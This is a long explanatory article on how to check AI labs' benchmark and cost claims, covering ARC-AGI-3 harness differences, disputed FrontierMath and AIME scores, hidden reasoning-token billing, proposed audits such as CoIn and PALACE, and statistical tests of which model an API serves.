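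This saves money because rereading old reasoning costs less than producing it again. Astra costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Suppose it needs 2,000 tokens of reasoning to work out a game. Producing them again on each of 200 moves would cost $20, while rereading them each time would cost $4, or less with a discount for cached input. The real saving is harder to calculate because the preserved reasoning grows with every move until compaction shortens it. With its earlier reasoning available, the model may also need fewer moves.

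ARC Prize measured the adapter's effect on 167 combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses. The adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times as fast. These figures leave out combinations that Astra solved with only one harness, so they don't measure the adapter's effect over the whole benchmark.

OpenAI reported an even larger effect for Sol. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI turned on preserved reasoning and compaction, and Sol used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI gave figures only for the two settings together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

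The bottom row of Astra's table suggests that preserved reasoning may not be the whole explanation. With effort set to "none", the adapter still raised Astra's score by 61.5 points. If that setting turns reasoning off, there was little reasoning to preserve, and most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handled the rest of the conversation. With the standard harness, Astra also scored higher at "none" (35.2%) than at "low" (17.5%). Without private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard harness keeps. The published replays could help test this.

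### Which harness is fair

OpenAI recommends that evaluators use preserved reasoning and compaction because ChatGPT and Codex use them. OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but its argument is reasonable if the evaluation is meant to predict how well the model will work in those products.

In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet largely accepted this. He said that testers may use general-purpose settings that are available to every API customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but not harnesses that are designed to solve the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the report makes the settings and cost clear.

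ARC Prize now reports both results because it thinks they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with it. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its developer built for it.

More specialised harnesses can have an even greater effect. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and use it to plan. With this harness, called Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, compared with 13.33% in ARC Prize's test. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 98.98%.

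For the Schema scores, Zeng and colleagues used a stronger model or setting to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the higher of the two results. A second attempt could therefore raise the total through luck but never lower it. They disclose the rule and say that ARC Prize has not verified the scores. A fair cost comparison would include both attempts.

ARC Prize lists outside submissions on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported. It verifies a few exceptional entries by running them itself. Under its policy, the entrant must supply open-source code that starts from a single notebook and finishes within 12 hours. Staff inspect the code, replace the public tasks with semi-private ones and run it. This checks the whole system, including the harness, so the entrant can't leave out a step that contributed to the score.

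### The comparison with 7.8%

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%. Many readers saw that number next to Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that this comparison mixes two tests, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%.

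That is still a gain of 55 points. With preserved reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% in OpenAI's test and Astra scored 99.9% in ARC Prize's, a gap of about 62 points, although Sol played the public games and Astra played the semi-private ones. Astra's improvement over Sol is therefore large with either kind of harness, and the misleading comparison exaggerates it by combining the lowest score with the highest.

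TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. Sol scored much lower with the same two features, which suggests that the adapter could not have produced 99.9% without a capable model. TNW itself notes that any developer can use the adapter's features.

The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but OpenAI's figure came from the public games, while ARC Prize uses the semi-private ones for verified scores. The choice of games also affects the score. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

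Even ARC Prize makes it easy to confuse the two harnesses, because its *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model family without naming the harness. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, the same comparison that TNW criticised.

### The results of December 2026

ARC Prize published its results for the year on 4 December 2026. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a provider adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. The table below combines Faisal's figures with ARC Prize's. Its adapter score for Claude Fable 5.2 is 97.72%, which is unlabelled in ARC Prize's list but almost certainly comes from the adapter because it is far above the model's standard score.

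| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

GPT-6.2 Astra ranks first with the adapter, but Fable 5.2 leads by almost 11 points with the standard harness. The adapter scores are now so close to the maximum that they barely separate the models. The standard harness still separates them, although part of the difference may come from how well each model performs without features that its developer expects it to have.

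The same event included competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, where entrants submit a complete system and the organisers limit its hardware and running time. Yi-Chia Chen won on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system from these competitions that used an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. It scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard within a twelve-hour limit on four Nvidia L4 chips, and 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard within nine hours on a single larger chip. The system had no internet access, so it could not send difficult tasks to a stronger model elsewhere.

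These limits cap inference compute without relying on reported token counts. The ARC-AGI-2 run could use at most 48 chip-hours. An L4 is a much smaller chip than an H100, so even at the worked example's H100 price of $2 an hour, the run would cost at most $96. This figure excludes the cost of training and developing the system, which included reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). It also isn't directly comparable with Astra's bill, because OpenAI's list prices include its margin and the two systems played different sets of games.

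### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

The best-known rerun that failed to reproduce a reasoning model's claimed score involved FrontierMath, a set of several hundred original math problems created by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI said that the o3 preview had solved more than 25% of the problems, when no other model had reached 2%. Epoch tested the released o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%.

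Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful internal harness or more inference compute. The two tests also used different versions of the benchmark, with 180 problems in OpenAI's test and 290 in Epoch's.

The change in the problem set probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers, while 10% of 290 is 29. If Epoch's larger set included all 180 older problems, the released model solved at most 29 of them, or 16%, and fewer if it solved any of the 110 newer ones.

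Compute is a more likely explanation. OpenAI had said that its 25% came from a high-compute setting, and TechCrunch noted that the company's December chart also included a lower score close to Epoch's. OpenAI had also confirmed to ARC Prize that the o3 it sold in April was a different model from the preview. Any of these differences could have lowered the score, and Epoch could not test them separately because it could run neither the preview nor OpenAI's internal harness.

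Many people were already suspicious of the result because of how OpenAI had supported the benchmark. The company had funded FrontierMath, but Epoch disclosed this only on the day OpenAI presented o3, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems hadn't known about the funding. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch held back a set. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

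Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI kept to that agreement. Epoch's lower score isn't good evidence that OpenAI broke it, since a model trained on the solutions should have done well in Epoch's test too, unless OpenAI used the solutions only for the preview. A score on the held-back problems would be more informative. ARC Prize, by contrast, gives donors no special access to its hidden tasks.

FrontierMath figures also changed around Astra's launch. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found changes to five metrics. OpenAI first gave Anthropic's Fable 5.1 a FrontierMath score of 87.8%, then 78% and finally 83%. The company told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the harness and the run. The drop from 87.8% to 78% is larger than that, and readers can't tell which of these conditions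 changed.

### Grok 3 and the 64-sample vote

In February 2025, xAI published a chart in which two versions of its Grok 3 model beat OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort on the 2025 AIME problems. OpenAI employees objected that the chart included a "cons@64" score for Grok but not for o3-mini. For a cons@64 (consensus) score, the model answers each question 64 times and submits its most common answer. On a single attempt, both versions of Grok scored below o3-mini.

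A vote helps when the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, and no wrong answer appears more than 10% of the time. Among 64 samples, about 26 will be right and the most common mistake will appear about six times. The vote will almost always choose correctly, even though most individual attempts are wrong. If one particular mistake is more common than the right answer, voting makes the result worse.

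A 64-sample vote uses about 64 times as many output tokens as a single attempt. In the earlier worked example, that would raise the cost of one question from $0.51 to about $33. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past. Even if he was right, readers needed either single-attempt scores for both models or consensus scores for both to compare them.

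This dispute was easier to resolve than the one over o3 because it was about a known rule for combining samples, and nobody had to suspect that either side's score was false.

### When a rerun falls short

A failed rerun shows that the model the tester reached did not achieve the company's score under the tester's conditions. If the shortfall is too large to be chance and the tester used the model as an ordinary customer would, customers shouldn't expect the advertised result. To show that the company's score was false, the tester would also have to use the same model and run conditions as the company.

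Sometimes a customer can't rerun a benchmark under the lab's conditions at any price. When OpenAI revised its launch announcement for Astra, it raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher figure came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell for Sol. An outsider using the strongest available setting could therefore get a lower score even if OpenAI reported its result accurately. The provider may also have changed the model behind the API since the original test.

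A tester who can control the conditions learns much more by changing one at a time. ARC Prize kept Astra at maximum effort and changed only the harness, which raised the score by 36 points. A similar experiment with o3 would have required OpenAI to run the preview on Epoch's problems twice at the same compute limit, once with OpenAI's internal harness and once with Epoch's.

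## Bills and hidden token counts

Anyone who reruns a benchmark through an API gets a bill, so they don't have to estimate the cost from another model's price as ARC Prize did for the o3 preview. But the provider calculates the bill from its own token count, and the customer may never see most of those tokens.

### What benchmark bills show

*RealityBench* (2026) tests how well models that can read images document people's physical work. For each model, it lists the token prices, the average number of tokens per test item and the cost of all 1,378 items. Six of the cheaper models show how little the price of a token reveals about the bill:

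| Model | Output price per million tokens | Reasoning tokens per item | Cost of the test set | Rank by output price | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | $0.50 | 1,460 | $1.30 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | 751 | $0.69 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.20 | 4,903 | $8.67 | 5 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.20 | 482 | $1.18 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | $2.50 | 0 | $0.73 | 7 | 3 |
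| Qwen 3.8 27B | $3.00 | 2,763 | $12.36 | 8 | 13 |

An output token from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite costs twice as much as one from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, but running the whole test with Gemini cost a twelfth as much because Gemini did no reasoning. The table covers only costs, so it doesn't show which model is better value, and DeepSeek's reasoning may have produced better answers.

A reader can check these costs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash read an average of 786 prompt tokens per item, at $0.30 per million, and wrote 5,046 tokens of reasoning and answer, at $1.20 per million:

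*(786 × $0.30 + 5,046 × $1.20) / 1,000,000 = $0.00629 per item*

Multiplying the cost per item by 1,378 items gives $8.67, the listed cost. The same calculation reproduces the other five costs to the cent. This confirms that the testers applied the prices correctly, but the token counts could still be wrong.

Anthropic reports a single output token count that combines reasoning and answer. The testers counted the tokens in the visible reply with Anthropic's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), subtracted that number from the total, and treated the remainder as reasoning. They had to trust Anthropic's total. If that total were too high, the excess would appear in the table as reasoning.

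Bills can also show how much the last few points on a benchmark cost. *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about analog circuits, compares each model's score with its bill for 150 answers. The lowest bill for a score of about 88% is under $3, and for about 95% it is about $8. Reaching the top score, 3.5 points higher, costs another $20. Each point therefore costs about 70 cents between 88% and 95%, and about $5.70 above that.

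Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the top score, but it writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon, at the same price per token. Recent versions of Claude Fable and Claude Opus cost more than twice as much as Carbon without beating its score. A company could truthfully advertise a very low cost or a very high score on this benchmark, so readers should check that the cost and the score come from the same run.

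Some other benchmarks cost much more per problem than *Razavi-Bench*, where the top score cost about 19 cents per answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) puts the cost of physics problems at under $3 each. Three dollars buys 300,000 output tokens from GPT-6.2 Sol, but only 60,000 from GPT-6 Astra.

### When the model with the lower price costs more

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, measured how often the model with the lower list price had the higher bill. They ran eight reasoning models on a range of tasks, including competition mathematics, science questions and programming, and compared each pair of models on each task. They defined list price as the input price plus the output price.

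In the latest version of the study, from May 2026, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of 336 comparisons, which covered every pair of eight models on each of 12 tasks. The list price of Google's Gemini 3 Flash was 80% lower than that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, but its bill for all the tasks was 38% higher.

The first version of the study, from March, had nine tasks and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. The May version added tasks in which a model works as an agent over many turns, and some models needed ten times as many turns as others. These tasks may have raised the share of reversals, but the set of models also changed, so comparing the two percentages doesn't isolate the effect of the new tasks.

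A model with a lower price per token can still cost more per answer if it uses enough extra reasoning tokens. On one competition problem about a lottery, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both found the correct answer, and their visible solutions were 562 and 586 tokens long. But GPT-5.2 used 461 reasoning tokens and Gemini used 11,749. Gemini's answer cost 3.7 cents and GPT-5.2's cost 1.4 cents, even though Gemini's output price was $3 per million tokens and GPT-5.2's was $14.

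To test whether reasoning caused most of the reversals, Chen and colleagues recalculated the bills in the March version without charging for reasoning tokens. Reversals per task fell from an average of 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. The rest came from differences in the length of prompts and visible answers.

In Chen and colleagues' most extreme example, Gemini 3 Flash cost $219.47 to run on MMLU-Pro, a set of 3,000 knowledge questions. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $7.84, 28 times less, although it had the higher list price. But the researchers ran Haiku with its extended thinking turned off, while Gemini's thinking was always on. GPT-5.2 is a fairer comparison because it also reasoned. It cost $35.15 on the same questions, about a sixth as much as Gemini, despite its higher list price.

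*The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out two broader limits. Chen and colleagues ran each model at only one reasoning setting, and a different setting could remove or create a reversal. They also analysed cost separately from quality. The model with the larger bill may have answered more questions correctly, which could have made it cheaper per correct answer.

*The Price of Thinking* found that omitting the reasoning setting from a request has different effects on different models, even models from the same provider. Claude Sonnet 5, for example, defaults to high effort and sets its own amount of thinking, so a user who wants no thinking has to turn it off explicitly. A report that lists only "default settings" may therefore be comparing one model at high effort with another at a much lower one.

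Which of two models costs less to run can also change from one task to the next. GPT-5.2 cost $68.67 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $41.23. On the AIME mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 cost less, at $6.19 compared with $9.45. A lower bill on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model will cost less on others.

### How much a bill varies between runs

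Chen and colleagues ran three models six times on each of 60 AIME problems to measure how much the bill for a single question varies. In the most extreme case, one run used 9.7 times as many reasoning tokens as another run of the same question.

That case came from GPT-5 Mini, the least consistent of the three models. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) averaged 0.38 per question, compared with 0.24 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Gemini 3 Flash. If an outsider repeats a single question and gets twice the published cost, that is therefore very weak evidence that the published figure is wrong.

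The bill for a whole benchmark is much steadier, because expensive and cheap runs partly cancel out. If the questions cost about the same on average and vary independently, the relative standard error of the total is the coefficient of variation divided by the square root of the number of questions. For GPT-5 Mini on 60 questions, this gives:

*0.38 / √60 ≈ 0.05*

The total would typically vary by about 5%, and the difference between two such totals by about 7%. If a company's bill for these 60 questions were 30% below an outsider's, chance probably wouldn't explain the gap, and the outsider should look for a difference in the run conditions. Chance matters more when a few hard questions account for most of the bill.

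### Price per token and price per task

Claims that AI is getting cheaper can refer to the price of a token or the price of a completed task. The two are related by a simple formula:

*cost per task = price per token × tokens per task*

If the price per token halves but a model uses three times as many tokens, the task costs 50% more. *Razavi-Bench* found that the cost of a full-credit answer to any given question has risen over time, because answers grew longer faster than tokens became cheaper.

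The same study also found that costs fell by other measures. Among pooled questions that models had answered with full credit both before 2026 and since July 2026, the median cost of such an answer fell from 5.2 cents to 3.9 cents. The median fell because cheaper models had become able to answer correctly, even though the cost within each question rose. The cost of reaching a given overall score also fell sharply. A company could choose any of these measures and report an accurate number.

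For Epoch AI, Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cost of reaching a fixed score with the cheapest model able to do so at each date. Across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, that cost fell about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year.

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the study, gives an example from the GPQA science benchmark. A score of 75% cost about $0.30 per question with a model that OpenAI released on 31 January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 per question, a 725-fold reduction. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the release date suggests they mean o3-mini.

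Luna's answers cost little because it had a low price per token and used few tokens. *RealityBench* lists its output price as $1.20 per million tokens, so $0.0004 pays for at most 333 output tokens. Luna therefore could not have done much hidden reasoning on an average question.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that token prices fell much more slowly. The study combines 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores and covers January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu tracked the price of each existing model and found that it fell by only about 7% a year. Companies rarely cut the price of a model they already sold.

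Most of the improvement came from new models that could do more at a similar price. If a company sells a model for $10 per million tokens and then adds a better one at the same price, an index of each model's own price doesn't change, although customers now get more for $10. Zhu therefore built a hedonic index, which estimates how the price of a given level of quality changes. It fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%, but did not fall between January and July 2026.

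A 40% fall means getting 1.7 times cheaper each year, compared with 13 times for Roodman's measure. Both numbers can be right because they measure different things. If a new model reaches the same score with a tenth of the tokens at the same price per token, Roodman's measure falls tenfold and Zhu's index stays the same. Roodman's measure also follows only the cheapest model that reaches each score, while Zhu's index covers the whole range of models on sale.

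Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, but the data did not establish a decline. The token counts came from a single measurement that Artificial Analysis made in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply them to earlier months. They also covered only 14 of the 87 models that were cheapest for their level of performance in Epoch AI's data. Zhu therefore says the result can't be used to test Roodman's. In August 2026, CatalystNeuro's blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* used Artificial Analysis's costs per task to estimate that a given level of ability cost about a thirtieth as much as a year earlier.

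Estimates of how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality can also be too high if models have trained on the benchmark questions, because their scores then overstate their quality. Zhu examined nine of the benchmarks that connect older and newer models and found patterns consistent with such training in six. Removing these six hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered the estimated annual price decline under two of Zhu's three methods for handling measurement error. The reductions were 0.40 and 0.51 on a logarithmic scale, where the main estimate is 0.51.

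These trends provide a rough check on individual claims. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall fastest soon after a model first reaches a score, by about 75-fold a year, and that the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. OpenAI's 390-fold reduction for GPT-5.2 Pro on ARC-AGI took about a year, a rate about five times even the early one. The claim could still be right, because progress may have been unusually fast on ARC-AGI. But if the baseline is the released o3's price after the cut, the reduction is 39-fold, which would be unremarkable.

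### Counting tokens in visible text

All these costs depend on accurate token counts, and an outsider can't always verify a count even when the whole text is visible. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) uses the word "Damascus" as an example. A model can produce it as a single token or as four: "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". The customer sees the same word either way but pays four times as much for four tokens.

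If the provider's tokenizer is public, a customer can run the text through it and count the tokens. But the tokenizer gives only its standard way of splitting the text. A language model generates one token at a time and can produce the same word from a different sequence of tokens. A provider may therefore be reporting honestly even if its count differs from the customer's.

The paper shows that charging by the token gives providers a financial incentive to report more tokens than the model used. In experiments with open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Ministral families, the extra revenue from overcharging exceeded the cost of computing the false report.

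The proposed solution is to charge by the character. For the provider to have nothing to gain from either version of "Damascus", the price of the single token must equal the combined price of the four pieces:

*price("Damascus") = price("Da") + price("ma") + price("s") + price("cus")*

The same must hold for every other way of splitting the word, including into single letters. So if all characters have the same price, the price of any token is that price times its number of characters. The paper proves that only a price proportional to the number of characters removes the incentive.

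Suppose a provider charges $10 per million tokens, and its tokens average four characters. Charging $2.50 per million characters would bring in the same revenue on average. "Damascus" has eight characters, so it would always cost $0.00002, instead of $0.00001 as one token or $0.00004 as four. The provider would earn more on long tokens and less on short ones, because generating a token takes about the same computation whatever its length. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* notes that charging by character would also be fairer to people who write in languages other than English, because tokenizers tend to split their text into more tokens.

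Charging by the character would help customers much less with reasoning models, because they can count the characters in a visible answer but not in the hidden reasoning that makes up most of the bill. A character count is also a poorer guide to computation than a token count, so anyone estimating operations would still need the provider to report tokens.

### CoIn: committing to the hidden reasoning

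Some researchers have designed ways to audit hidden reasoning without revealing it. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, propose a system in which the provider commits to a record of the reasoning and an outside auditor checks parts of it. The record consists of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a piece of text. The audit works as follows:

1. The provider divides the hidden reasoning into blocks. Using an embedding model that the auditor has chosen, it computes one embedding for each block and one for each token. The two together form the token's fingerprint.
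2. The provider applies a hash function to each fingerprint. This produces a short code that changes completely if the fingerprint changes at all. It then combines the codes in pairs and hashes them again, repeating this until a single code, the root, remains.
3. The provider gives the root to the auditor. It can no longer change any fingerprint without changing the root.
4. If a customer doubts a bill, the auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints, along with the codes needed to recalculate the root. If the result matches, those fingerprints were in the original record.
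5. Two small neural networks then check the content. One estimates whether the sampled tokens fit their block, and the other whether the block is relevant to the visible answer.
6. If the scores are too low, the auditor checks more blocks. If no check succeeds before the blocks run out, the auditor flags the bill.

The tree of codes makes the audit practical for long texts. The provider pads a record of 50,000 tokens to the next power of two, which gives the tree 65,536 (2¹⁶) entries at the bottom. The auditor therefore needs only 16 other codes to connect any fingerprint to the root.

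The content check is necessary because a provider could fill the record with irrelevant text and charge for it. Sun and colleagues tested the check on reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 produced for medical, programming, mathematical and general questions. They trained the networks on 20,000 examples from each of five datasets and evaluated them on another 1,000 from each. Since R1's reasoning is visible, they could insert false tokens and know which records were inflated.

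CoIn detected up to 94.7% of the inflated records, but only 40.1% when false tokens made up 10% of the record. Such small overcharges could still be worth a lot of money to a provider with many customers.

Repeated audits would help. If each audit had an independent 40.1% chance of detecting this 10% inflation, the chance of at least one detection in five audits would be:

*1 − (1 − 0.401)⁵ ≈ 92%*

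But false alarms accumulate in the same way. If an audit flagged 5% of honest bills, an honest provider would have a 23% chance of at least one flag in five audits. An auditor would need to account for this when setting the threshold for an accusation.

CoIn also needs the provider's cooperation, since the provider computes the embeddings and builds the tree. An outsider can't use it on a commercial model whose developer hasn't adopted it.

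### PALACE: predicting the length of the reasoning

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, tried to avoid relying on the provider to respond to the auditor's requests during the audit. Their system, PALACE, uses only the prompt and the visible answer to predict how much hidden reasoning a question should have needed.

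The auditor first trains a small language model on examples that contain a prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. The model learns by trial and error, and receives a higher reward the closer its prediction is to the true length:

*reward = max(0, 1 − |predicted length − true length| / true length)*

If the true length is 10,000 tokens, a prediction of 8,000 gets a reward of 0.8 and a prediction of 25,000 gets 0. The auditor trains separate versions for different subjects, and another program picks the right one for each prompt. PALACE then compares the prediction with the count on the bill and flags the bill if the difference is too large.

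Wang and colleagues tested PALACE on reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model trained to imitate it, using questions from mathematics, programming, medicine and general subjects. In one test, 63.81% of its predictions were within 33% of the true length, while no competing method reached 50%. Simple neural networks did even worse in an earlier test by Sun and colleagues, with 20% to 29% of predictions within 25% of the true length.

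Even so, 36% of PALACE's predictions in that test were off by more than a third, so an auditor who flagged every difference that large would wrongly flag 36% of an honest provider's bills. A single flag is very weak evidence of overcharging, so the auditor has to look at many bills together. Random errors then tend to cancel out, but systematic ones don't. If PALACE consistently underestimated the reasoning for a certain type of question, an honest provider would appear to be overcharging for all questions of that type.

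Better training may not solve this, because the length of the reasoning varies so much between runs. Even if an auditor knew the exact average length for every question, about 35% of the predictions would be off by more than a third, assuming the lengths were normally distributed and varied as much as GPT-5 Mini's did on the AIME problems. A predictor that used only the question could not do better, though the visible answer might contain clues about how long the reasoning was in a particular run.

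PALACE also depends on the provider for its training data. The training examples must contain the hidden reasoning, so for a commercial model they have to come from the company under audit. Wang and colleagues assume that the company would release a dataset and certify that its own model had generated it.

To show how much money a miscount of hidden tokens could involve, both audit papers use an estimated bill of $66,772 for the o3 preview's six-sample run on ARC-AGI's public tasks. PALACE's paper calculates that a 30% error in the count could have cost more than $12,000. The estimate uses o1-pro's price, however, and at o3-pro's price the same error would have cost about $1,600.

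### A sequential statistical test

Velasco and colleagues (2025) designed a third audit for cases in which the customer can see the reasoning but not how the model split it into tokens. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a statistical test based on martingales, which are mathematical models of a fair game. The test checks whether a provider's reported token counts are consistent as a group.

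Tests of this type keep a running score, which can be thought of as the winnings of a gambler who bets that the provider is overcharging. The score starts at 1. After each response, the auditor multiplies it by a factor that is above 1 if the reported count is higher than expected for that text, and below 1 if it is lower. The auditor chooses the factors so that they average exactly 1 when the provider is honest. An honest provider's score can still rise by luck, but large rises are unlikely:

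*probability that the score ever reaches 1/α ≤ α*

With α set to 0.05, the auditor accuses the provider only if the score reaches 20. An honest provider then has at most a 5% chance of being accused, no matter how many responses the auditor checks. If the auditor instead repeated an ordinary statistical test after every response and stopped at the first significant result, luck would eventually produce a false accusation.

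How long it takes to detect a dishonest provider depends on how much it inflates its counts. If the false counts made the score grow steadily by 5% per response, the score would pass 20 after 62 responses, because 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. At 1% growth per response, it would take 302 responses.

The auditor must know what token count to expect from an honest provider, which depends on how likely the model is to split a text into tokens in each possible way. The auditor can calculate these probabilities independently for an open-weight model, but has to get them from the provider for a closed one. The test also doesn't work on hidden reasoning, because the auditor has no text for which to calculate an expected count.

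### Evidence that the provider supplies

Hoque and colleagues found that false token counts can pass audits that rely on evidence the provider supplies. Passing such an audit is therefore weaker evidence of an accurate count than the audit's detection rate suggests, because researchers usually measure that rate on the types of inflation they designed the audit to catch. Stronger evidence would have to come from something the provider doesn't control, such as a token meter that runs on secure hardware and signs each count.

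Another approach uses only what an ordinary customer can observe. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) presents such a "black-box" audit for token inflation. Any such audit has to distinguish inflation from the natural variation between runs, which can be almost tenfold for a single question.

Labs could overcharge their customers, but that is not evidence that any lab has. CoIn and PALACE took their hidden reasoning from models whose full output the researchers could see, and the researchers created the false tokens in CoIn's tests themselves. A provider that inflated its counts would also make its models look more expensive in every independent comparison of cost per task.

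An accurate token count can still include reasoning that the customer didn't need. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider could raise its revenue by making its model think longer than necessary, even if the reasoning were visible. A token audit would not detect this, since the model did generate every token. Comparing the cost of reaching the same score with different models or effort settings is a better way to find this waste.

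For benchmark claims, the more relevant risk is a token count that is too low. A lab that advertises a low cost per task benefits from reporting fewer tokens, and it loses no revenue by underreporting when it runs the benchmark itself. The count could also be incomplete without intent to mislead, for example if it covered only one of several samples behind an answer. CoIn would not detect the missing tokens, because its record contains only the reasoning the provider puts into it.

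## Testing which model is answering

Rerunning a benchmark through an API checks an announced result only if the API serves the model that produced it, at the same numerical precision. Precision is the number of bits used to store each parameter. Lowering it, called quantisation, makes a model cheaper to run. An 8-bit copy takes half the memory of a 16-bit one, so the chips read half as much data for each token. The customer may see the same model name and price for either copy.

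The loss in quality can change a benchmark result. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 endpoints (addresses at which providers serve a model) for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Providers sold six of them under labels such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8" (an 8-bit format). These six scored an average of 5.5 points lower than the 16-bit reference on one set of mathematics problems and 9 points lower on the 2025 AIME. A tester who used one of them could wrongly conclude that the developer had exaggerated its score. Unannounced updates cause the same problem. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model in a published evaluation may no longer be the one customers get.

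### Comparing two sets of outputs

Language models answer with some randomness, so two different replies don't prove that two different models wrote them. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, instead compare many replies with a two-sample test, a statistical method for deciding whether two sets of data come from the same source. For an open-weight model, the test works as follows:

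1. The tester runs the published weights on a trusted machine and collects several replies to each of about 25 prompts. These are the reference sample.
2. The tester sends the same prompts to the API, with the same settings, and collects as many replies.
3. For each pair of replies to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. This is their agreement.
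4. The program calculates the distance between the two samples:

*distance = average agreement within the reference + average agreement within the API's replies − 2 × average agreement between the two*

5. To set a threshold, the program shuffles all the replies into two random groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the tester concludes that the API serves something different.

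Suppose the tester asks the reference model and the API ten times each to name a colour in one word. The reference model answers "red" six times and "blue" four times, and the API returns "red" twice and "blue" eight times. The two words are the same in 46.7% of pairs of reference replies, 64.4% of pairs of API replies and 44% of pairs with one reply from each, so the distance is 0.467 + 0.644 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.231.

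About 17% of random shuffles of these 20 replies give a distance at least that large, so the test finds no significant difference. If each side had 40 replies in the same proportions, fewer than one shuffle in a thousand would do so, and the tester could be confident that the two sources differ.

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference, on models that they had quantised or watermarked (made to produce text with a hidden statistical mark). With an average of ten replies per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It almost always detected a swap for an unrelated model, but missed about a quarter of swaps between some closely related Llama models.

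They then tested 31 commercial endpoints for versions of Meta's Llama, run by nine companies, in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed only if its replies differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference, and 11 failed. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost at most 93 cents, so the work is affordable to repeat.

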